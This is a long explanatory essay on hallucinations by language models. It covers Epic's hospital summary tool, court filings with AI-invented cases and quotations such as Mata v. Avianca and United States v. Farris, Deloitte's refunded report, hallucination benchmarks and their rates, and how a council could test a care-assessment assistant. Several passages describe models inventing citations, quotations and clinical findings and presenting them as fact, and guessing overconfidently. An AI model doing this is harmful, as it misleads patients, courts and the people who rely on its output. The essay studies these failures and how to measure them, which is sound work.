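A hospital assistant should have an easier task, since the patient's notes contain the facts it needs. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint in which Bodanki and colleagues tested such a tool in seven hospitals. Epic builds the tool into its patient-record software, where it summarises the notes from a patient's stay.

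Bodanki and colleagues collected 706 summaries from 445 encounters. They built an AI agent that splits a summary into single claims and flags the hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries and tested it on five more, where it agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

The 12% is therefore a share of claims, though the headline "Twelve Percent of Time" could lead a reader to think that 88% of summaries had no errors. An average summary contained about 60 claims, of which the detector flagged about seven. The detector disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 test claims. If all such disagreements were false alarms, the true rate could be as low as 9%, and if all were misses, it could be as high as 15%. The test covered only five summaries, too few to rule out a larger error. The rate also gives a wrong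 date the same weight as an invented diagnosis.

The rate doesn't include omissions. On average, the tool drew on only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so this doesn't mean that it lost 94% of the information, but a summary can be faithful to the notes it used and still mislead if it misses a later note that corrected them. Some earlier omissions resulted from design limits. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an older Epic tool in San Diego that read only certain kinds of note and could handle at most 8,192 tokens, including its own summary.

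Researchers regenerated 385 summaries, and 37.9% of the new versions had the same meaning as the originals. A check that compares repeated answers would treat this low agreement as a warning sign, but two accurate summaries can differ because they select different facts.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science presents the 45.9% as a sign of distrust, but it is also worryingly high for a tool with about seven flagged claims per summary.

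### Comparing errors with human notes

Clinicians make mistakes in summaries too, so a high error rate doesn't show that a tool is worse than the people it assists. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated primary care records and identified 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. They labelled only one of the 11 a hallucination. In that case, the AI confabulated the reason for a real action. It wrote that a doctor increased a patient's diabetes medication because the condition was getting worse. In the record, the doctor did so because the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the patient hadn't yet had the repeat blood test.

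Another way to assess a tool is to estimate how much harm its errors could do. TechTarget reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians received draft summaries written overnight by a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers found a low potential for harm. A tool can make many unsupported claims and still have a low potential for harm if most of them are trivial, so this result doesn't contradict the preprint about Epic's tool.

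*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool at hospitals in Taiwan that uses a language model to prepare notes for the next shift of nurses. During testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. The developers told it not to introduce new values and required a nurse to confirm every note, but they still considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They now display temperatures and other vital signs directly from the record, so a busy nurse no longer has to catch temperatures the model invents there. They use the model only for narrative information, where it seemed more reliable.

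NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, chose a weaker safeguard for its AI-written summaries. Every fact now links to the original clinical note, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). The links make checking faster, but a clinician still has to open them.

### Court filings with invented citations

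The best-known incident record is a public database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, up from 1,455 in mid-May. Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

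Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, though he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing, so it records failures of human checking as well as of models.

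Its most famous entry, *Mata v. Avianca*, shows one way that checking can fail. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more false citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking a model for the text of a case presupposes that the case exists, which pressures the model to produce a text when the lawyer most needs an independent check.

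Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 American cases in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. The tool is unidentified in most of the lawyers' cases. Products sold to lawyers appear in roughly 30 to 40 entries and ChatGPT in 57, but comparing these counts would require knowing how often lawyers use each tool.

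A rising count of court filings with hallucinations can mean that models hallucinate more, that more people use them, or that judges have learned what to look for. A falling count is just as ambiguous. Robert reports that the count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

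He may be right, but delay probably explains some of the fall. A filing enters the database only after a court has dealt with it and Charlotin has learned of the decision. If cases were spread evenly through the second quarter, about 1,630 of those in the November figures dated from before 17 May. The database listed only 1,455 on that day, so it must have gained about 175 later. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. *Who Checks the Citations?*, from May 2026, counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and described the number as growing each year.

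### Counts with a denominator

To turn such counts into a rate, researchers have to examine filings that nobody complained about. Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park did this for millions of filings from 2015 to 2025. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), roughly 6% of citations were defective in every year of the sample, including the years before generative AI became common, and there was no spike in invalid case citations.

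This helps correct the impression that fake cases have flooded the courts, but it doesn't show that hallucinations are absent or harmless. If hallucinations raised the share of defective citations from 6.0% to 6.1%, they would add one bad citation per thousand, which could go unnoticed among ordinary human errors. Sobel, Liu and Park stress how hard it is to tell hallucinations from human errors at scale. They also point out that a citation with a technical mistake often still leads a reader to the right case, while an invented citation can't.

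In science, however, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp increase in references to nonexistent works after language models came into wide use. A conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932 hallucinated references. The legal and scientific results may differ because Yin looked specifically for nonexistent works, whereas the 6% of legal citations found defective probably includes many mistakes in references to real cases.

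### How false quotations reached an appeals court

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) describes how a single brief went wrong. Steven Howe, a lawyer whom the court had appointed, was challenging a longer sentence that his client received for leading others in drug trafficking. The error passed through several points where someone could have stopped it:

1. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, by then part of Westlaw, which wrote a first draft. A program could have searched the cited sources for each quotation before releasing the draft. The judges don't report whether CoCounsel did so, but Howe accepted that it had produced three quotations that no legal authority contains.
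2. Howe spent six hours adding to the draft. If he had read *United States v. Washington*, he would have seen that the court upheld a longer sentence of this kind, although his brief said that the court had reversed it.
3. He filed the brief without properly checking its citations.
4. He prepared his reply brief in the same way, and it repeated two of the false quotations. A check at this stage could have led him to correct both documents.
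5. The judges noticed that the first brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They looked up the quotations, couldn't find them, and ordered Howe to explain himself.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers often point out fake cases, but the judges in *Farris* don't mention any objection from the prosecutors. The file name gave the judges one reason to check for fake cases, and a more careful lawyer would have changed it.

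The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. The judges cited the audit by Magesh and colleagues in warning that a trusted vendor's tool can also be wrong.

Looking up the citations in a database wouldn't have exposed the errors in this brief, because all the cited authorities exist. A search for the exact quotations would have caught the invented wording but not the false account of *Washington*. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyer in a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, admitted to revising a brief with AI and filed a correction the day after the other side complained. The new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

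Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, leaves the remedy to its customers. *GenAI hallucinations are still pervasive in legal filings* (Warren, 2025), on the company's website, calls "better lawyering" the cure. The Sixth Circuit also rightly holds lawyers responsible, but *Farris* shows that doing so gives a client little protection when the lawyer is the only reliable check.

Howe's account doesn't show whether pressure contributed to the false quotations. A brief has to argue for one side, so asking for a brief implies that supporting cases exist, and a model may invent them if it finds none. To test this, a researcher could give CoCounsel the same trial documents twice, asking once for a brief and once for a neutral account of the law.

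### A refund for a government report

Invented sources also reach readers who have no opponent or judge to check them. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* explains that an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The department paid 440,000 Australian dollars and published Deloitte's report in July 2025.

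Tadros and Karp (2025) found that a $440k report Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department cited three academic works that don't exist and attributed a made-up quote to a Federal Court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, raised the alarm after the report had been public for weeks (Newsday, 2025). In October, the department replaced it with a version that removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, according to SightsIn Plus.

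According to Fortune (2025), Deloitte wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the report's findings. If so, the findings never depended on the deleted sources, which only made them look better supported. Anyone at Deloitte or the department could have discovered that the works didn't exist by searching for their titles. The refund shows that no one did so in time, but it can't show how many other reports contain invented sources, because most are never read by anyone who knows the field as well as Rudge does.

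## How hallucination benchmarks count and why their rates differ

Unlike incident records, benchmarks give every model the same questions and grade every answer. But their publishers divide the number of errors by different totals, so one model can have several hallucination rates, all correctly calculated from the same answers.

### Three rates from one set of answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual knowledge test of the same name, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business. The test comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources. The models under test answer in their own words, without search.

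In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, with 57% of questions right. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reports that its hallucination rate on the same test was 86%. The two figures add up to more than 100% because right answers don't enter the second one:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 failed to answer 43 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those 43, or about 37, and declined the other six or got them partly right. If we treat all six as declined, the 37 wrong answers are:

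- 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly;
- 37% of all the questions;
- 39% of the 94 questions it attempted.

A hospital needs the 37% to estimate how many errors to expect per hundred questions, while a doctor who already has an answer on the screen needs the 39% to judge how likely it is to be wrong. The 86% comes closest to measuring how readily the model guesses when it doesn't know, but it is a poor guide to how often the model is wrong.

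The different totals are easy to mix up. Live in the Future divides 86 by 57 and concludes that GPT-5.5 gives 1.51 confident wrong answers for every right one. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

A model's rate under this definition can also rise when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. If the next version learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions, the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%, with the same number of wrong answers.

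### Current models on AA-Omniscience

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the test, which has 3,000 questions, some public and some private. Across 86 models, average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points, so there is little sign that developers have tuned their models to the public questions.

The table gives approximate results per 100 questions. The figures for both Gemini models and Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some counts are calculated from a model's net score, which is the number right minus the number wrong.

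| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Published or implied hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer wrong answers than either, but it leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

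Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's latest models. Only Fable 5.2 is more accurate than Astra. If Astra's accuracy is between those of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, it gets between 12 and 21 of every 100 questions wrong.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% in the table, probably because of the reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% with medium reasoning. Like the table's figure, Voss's 4.2% is a share of the questions Carbon didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. He puts Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which leaves at most 55 in every 100, so his rate amounts to at most about two wrong answers per 100 questions. With high reasoning,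 Carbon gets about five wrong.

Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of difficult questions. Artificial Analysis listed the same percentage for a version of Grok 4.20 in April, but as a share of the questions the model hadn't answered correctly. News reports often omit this qualification, which makes a model look worse than it is.

Changing a benchmark's questions can affect hallucination rates as much as changing the setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon a hallucination rate of 15% on the original test in September, compared with 4% on version 1.1 a month later. Artificial Analysis says it removed questions that had become too easy, but that can't fully explain the drop, because questions a model gets right don't enter its rate. Argon's wrong answers fell from about 450 in 6,000 to about 60 in 3,000, so something else must have changed, such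 as the grading, the other questions or the model. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest September rate on the original test as 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion weights. A program that always prints "I don't know" would have a rate of zero. Its net score, a fairer measure of its value, would also be zero.

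Models' net scores have improved a great deal. When the test came out in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original test.

An index that combines accuracy and the hallucination rate can fall when a model answers more questions correctly, even if it makes no more errors. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one of the nine questions in 100 that it doesn't attempt or gets partly right. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, or from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. The index would therefore fall slightly,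 a flaw the net score doesn't have.

### Summaries and search

The software company Vectara publishes a leaderboard that instead tests how models summarise documents they are given. A classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model checks whether the document supports each summary, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail. Voss gives rates from July 2026 of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

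These rates are much lower than most of those on AA-Omniscience, mainly because the task is easier. A model that summarises a document has all the facts in front of it, whereas AA-Omniscience was designed to test facts that many models don't know. The two tests also count different errors. Vectara counts statements that the document doesn't support, even if they are true, while AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers both tests under the heading of factuality and truthfulness, but their rates can't be used interchangeably.

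The share of summaries with an unsupported claim also depends on their length. If each summary makes ten claims and errors are independent, a rate of 3.3% per summary corresponds to about one unsupported claim in 300. Summaries from Epic's hospital tool make about 60 claims each. At the same rate per claim, about 18% of summaries that long would contain an error.

Older figures from the same leaderboard can be lower still. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that rate from October 2025. The difference doesn't by itself show that Gemini became nearly five times worse between versions 2.0 and 2.5, because the two models may have summarised different documents or been graded by different classifiers.

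Access to search can make an even larger difference. In tests by Kalai and colleagues with default settings, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly and about 44% incorrectly. Fan and colleagues report that with search it answered 95.1% correctly, so it answered at most 4.9% incorrectly. The HalluHard results show that search doesn't have the same effect on every task.

### What the laboratories report

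AI companies choose different headline figures for the same kind of test. Google reported SimpleQA accuracy when it announced Gemini 3, although the test's creators hadn't intended accuracy to be the main measure. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Opus 4.6 used the net score. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

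Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models from 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and published both their accuracy and their net scores. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which can be used to calculate the other rates. Because the published scores have two decimal places, each number in the table could be off by a point or two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
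|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 43 | 97% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 5 | 86% | 47% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 2 | 92% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 7 | 48% | 45% |

OpenAI could use these results to say that GPT-5 beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 12 points on accuracy. Anthropic could say that Claude had a higher net score and about half of GPT-5's hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it. Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers of the four models but has the highest hallucination rate by that definition. All of these statements are true, so a company can choose one that flatters its model.

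Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers would prevent most of this confusion, because readers could then calculate the other rates.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The net score subtracts one point for every error, but a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a mistake about how much weight an elevator can carry. A test can reflect such differences by changing the penalty, L. As in training with penalties, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds L / (1 + L), which is 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9.

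A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for declining. If a right answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues used this version because they consider it easier to understand.

Most tests that penalise errors apply the penalty only when calculating the score, without telling the model, so it can't adjust its caution to match. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored. Testing a model with several stated penalties shows whether it can guess when errors carry little or no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

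### Checking two answers against each other

Kalai and colleagues used the four models to test whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. With this safeguard, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, the system releases the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

When no rule was stated, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% but lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%. It cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and lowered its accuracy by seven points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models.

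The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The table shows average scores per question, without and then with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | L = 1, no rule stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
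| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the models were told the rule, the safeguard raised every score, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped. But it also helped when L was 1 and the models weren't told about the penalty (second column of scores), so the penalty alone was enough to make the safeguard worth adopting.

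Stating the rule did make a difference when errors carried no penalty (L = 0), but the safeguard worked differently in that case. The rule was never to abstain, so the system chose the better of the two answers instead of withholding inconsistent ones. The gains of one or two points come from this use of the second answer and don't show that abstaining had stopped lowering accuracy.

The benefit of open rubrics is clearer in the results without the safeguard. Telling the models that they would lose a point for an error raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models can therefore adjust their caution to some extent when the prompt states the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues also stated penalties in their prompts but saw much less adjustment.

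The models abstained more as the penalty L rose, but they remained badly overconfident and answered too often at the higher penalties. When L was 3 or 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the stated rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

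A scoring rule with no penalty for wrong answers can pressure a model to guess. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions. When the prompt told it to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. If it answered every question, as instructed, its wrong answers rose from about 30% to 54% of all questions.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. Their scoring also has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1974", which is different from a confident error. A hospital or law firm could use its system prompt to state the penalty for an error, so individual users wouldn't have to. The negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 suggest such an instruction wouldn't have made these four models cautious enough, even without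 a user insisting on an answer.

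## How to measure a hallucination rate when errors are costly

Suppose a council is thinking of buying an assistant that drafts care assessments. A social worker records an interview with an older client, a speech recogniser transcribes it, and a language model fills in the assessment. A typical draft contains about 40 claims about the client, including ratings from 0 (no help needed) to 4 (full help needed) for tasks such as washing and cooking. The social worker edits the draft, and a panel uses the final version to decide what care the council will pay for. Public benchmarks can't show how often this system would put an invented finding in a client's record, so the council needs its own test.

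### What counts as an error

The council should define errors before it sees any results. A hallucination here is a statement that the draft presents as a finding but that neither the interview nor the client's existing records support. Reviewers should count omissions separately, because a cautious assistant can avoid inventing things by leaving out important facts. They should also look for false claims that the interview or records do support. A client with memory problems may say that she cooks every day when she hasn't cooked for a year, and comparing the draft with the transcript won't reveal the error.

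Someone who knows the facts could catch such an error. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and graded the answers himself, so he could spot a wrong birth year or an invented award. A client or a relative could check a draft assessment in the same way.

Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. In CELCIS's February 2026 webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described a draft care record that mentioned symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had discussed in the recorded conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the mention. Other social workers told Bruff about smaller errors, such as misspelled names. The council could call an error serious if it might change a client's care, safety or eligibility for help. Eligibility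 is included because social work records help to determine it, as Joung, Nam and colleagues point out in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*.

Clinical researchers already use a similar scale. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, class an error as major if it could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Most of them work for Tortus AI, a London company, and they tested their own system for writing clinical notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from 18 versions of the system and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Of these hallucinations, 44% were major, or about one per 155 sentences checked. If major hallucinations were independent, 23% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one.

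A Japanese hospital applied the same scale to its discharge summaries. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. The study is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that fabrications should be counted separately.

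The rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per report. If 2% of claims are hallucinations and errors are independent, a 40-claim report has a 55% chance (1 − 0.98^40) of containing at least one. A person's risk also grows with each report written about them. If 5% of reports contain a serious error, a client who has four assessments has a 19% chance of at least one. The council should base its decision on serious errors per report, since the panel reads whole reports. Developers may find the rate per claim more useful for comparing versions, since it doesn't rise just because reports get longer.

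### Interviews that leave something out

Some interviews in the test must lack information that the form asks for, and the council has to be sure that it's missing. The council could model these interviews on De and Pavuluri's pain experiment, in which volunteers read neutral sentences in random order. It could hire actors to play clients from scripts that cover everything except, say, washing. After the recording, the council would toss a coin to decide whether the fictional client can wash without help. The transcript can't contain the answer, because it was decided after the actor spoke.

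Scripted interviews are tidier than real ones, so the council should also use real transcripts, with clients' consent, and delete everything about washing. Deletion is weaker evidence that the answer is missing, because a clue such as a remark about a new grab rail might remain. Several social workers who haven't seen the original should try to rate washing from the edited text. If any of them can, the council should drop the item.

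The test also needs interviews that do cover washing. Without them, an assistant that left every field blank would get a perfect score. Reviewers can record the results as follows.

| Interview | Entry for washing | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Covers washing | Right rating | Correct answer |
| Covers washing | Wrong rating | Wrong answer |
| Covers washing | "Not discussed" | False abstention |
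| Omits washing | "Not discussed" | Correct abstention |
| Omits washing | Rating marked as a guess | Hedge |
| Omits washing | Rating presented as a finding | Hallucination |

A rating in the last row is a hallucination even if it happens to match the coin toss.

If the assistant can state its confidence, the council should record that as well. De and Pavuluri asked each model to spread its probability over the ten pain levels and calculated:

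illusory confidence = confidence × max(0, 1 − H / 2.61)

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, in bits, and 2.61 is the entropy of the pain levels in the whole dataset. The score is 0 when the model's probabilities match how common each level is in the dataset, and 1 when the model puts all its probability on one level. The council could use the same formula for care ratings by replacing 2.61 with the entropy of its own past ratings.

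### Neutral and insistent requests

Every interview should go through the assistant with at least three neutral and three insistent wordings of the request. The council needs both because six of the seven models De and Pavuluri tested scored zero on illusory confidence with neutral prompts, so a test without pressure would have made those six look equally safe.

The insistent wordings should resemble what staff type when they are in a hurry. In one, a staff member might write that the panel meets at two and won't accept a blank field. In another, they might offer an opinion, such as "I'd put her at a 3 for washing." In a third, they might mention that the client's daughter is very worried and ask the assistant to confirm a high level of need. If staff can't type requests into the product, the council can instead compare a form that requires a rating with one that allows "not discussed".

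The results should include the hallucination rate for the worst wording as well as the average, because staff might use the worst one every day. Running each of 100 interviews with six wordings produces 600 drafts, but the statistics have to account for the fact that they come from only 100 interviews.

### From the recording to the final record

A model that does well on clean transcripts can still fail as part of a product. In the pain recordings, the speech recogniser's word error rate was about 5% for the clearest audio and 24% for the poorest. Bruff warned that these tools can perform worse for people with some accents or speech impediments. The test should start with audio, include a range of speakers, and use the same form and settings that the council's staff use.

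The test should also include ordinary conversations. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) describes a prototype in Austrian nursing homes that drafts notes from conversations between care workers and residents. The researchers began with four mock conversations, then recorded 40 real ones. Real use revealed requirements that the earlier stages hadn't. Every summary contained useful information, but every one also included something inaccurate or irrelevant.

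The social worker who edits the draft is part of the system too. Some of the people Bruff's team interviewed checked drafts line by line, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors. The council can measure this review by planting known errors in drafts about fictional clients and counting the errors that reviewers correct. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, about 1% of final reports will contain one. Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the real share of final reports with errors could be higher.

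### How many interviews to test

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent cases would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Statisticians therefore treat 1% as the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound. For n cases without an error, the limit is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

Bounding the rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. For a council that completes 2,000 assessments a year, a rate of 1% would mean 20 people with a serious error in their record, and 0.1% would mean two. If the test found one error, the council would need 473 cases instead of about 300 to bound the rate at 1%.

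Many reassuring results are weaker than they look because the samples were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave a confident pain score under the physician's demand, but the test involved only 51 volunteers, so the rate could still be almost 6%. Monperrus lists several models with zero hallucinations, but he asked each for a single biography. One biography without hallucinations is compatible with a per-biography error rate as high as 95%.

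The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test. A test with 300 neutral requests doesn't measure the error rate for insistent ones. A council that wants the same assurance for clients who speak with a strong accent needs to include about 300 of them in a test. Few councils could manage this alone, but several that use the same product could pool their tests.

### Claims from the same report

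Checking more claims in each report looks like a cheap way to enlarge the sample. But if the recogniser mishears a client throughout an interview, or the assistant confuses her with her sister, one report may contain many errors. The effective number of independent claims is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of claims, m is the number from each report, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same report. The correlation is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if all the claims in a report are right or wrong together. Suppose reviewers check 20 claims from each of 50 reports and the correlation is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 claims give about as much information as 208 independent claims. If none of the 1,000 is wrong, the upper limit is about 1.4% rather than 0.3%.

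However, a test that finds no errors can't be used to estimate how correlated errors are. In that case, the council would do better to check every claim in each report and count reports instead of individual claims. If fifty reports contain no errors, the upper limit on the share of reports with an error is about 6%.

Clustering also changes how many reports contain an error. With a 2% error rate per claim, independent errors would affect 55% of 40-claim reports. With a correlation of 0.2, a standard model of clustered errors (the beta-binomial) gives about 18%. If all the errors were in reports where every claim was wrong, only 2% of reports would be affected. The council therefore can't work out from a vendor's rate per claim how many clients have an error in their report.

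### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Three hundred reports contain about 12,000 claims, so the council may want a judge model to do some of the checking. The judge will miss some hallucinations and flag some sound claims. Its sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. People have to check a sample of claims by hand to estimate both. The true hallucination rate is then:

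(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 and flags 10% of claims, the formula gives a hallucination rate of 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. Among 1,000 claims, about 59 would be hallucinations, and the judge would flag 53 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 941 sound claims, or 47, so almost half of its 100 flags would be false alarms.

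Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by writing the flagged share as the sum of true and false alarms and solving for the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected figure can be too high or too low. With the judge in this example, the uncorrected figure is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when the true rate is above one third.

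When hallucinations are rare, the estimated rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the council estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 100 hallucinated and 100 sound claims, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 11% around the estimate of 5.9%, assuming 1,000 independent judged claims. Checking 1,000 sound claims by hand instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 3% to 9%. But if the judged claims come from only 50 reports, and are therefore equivalent to only 208 independent ones, it widens to about 1% to 11%.

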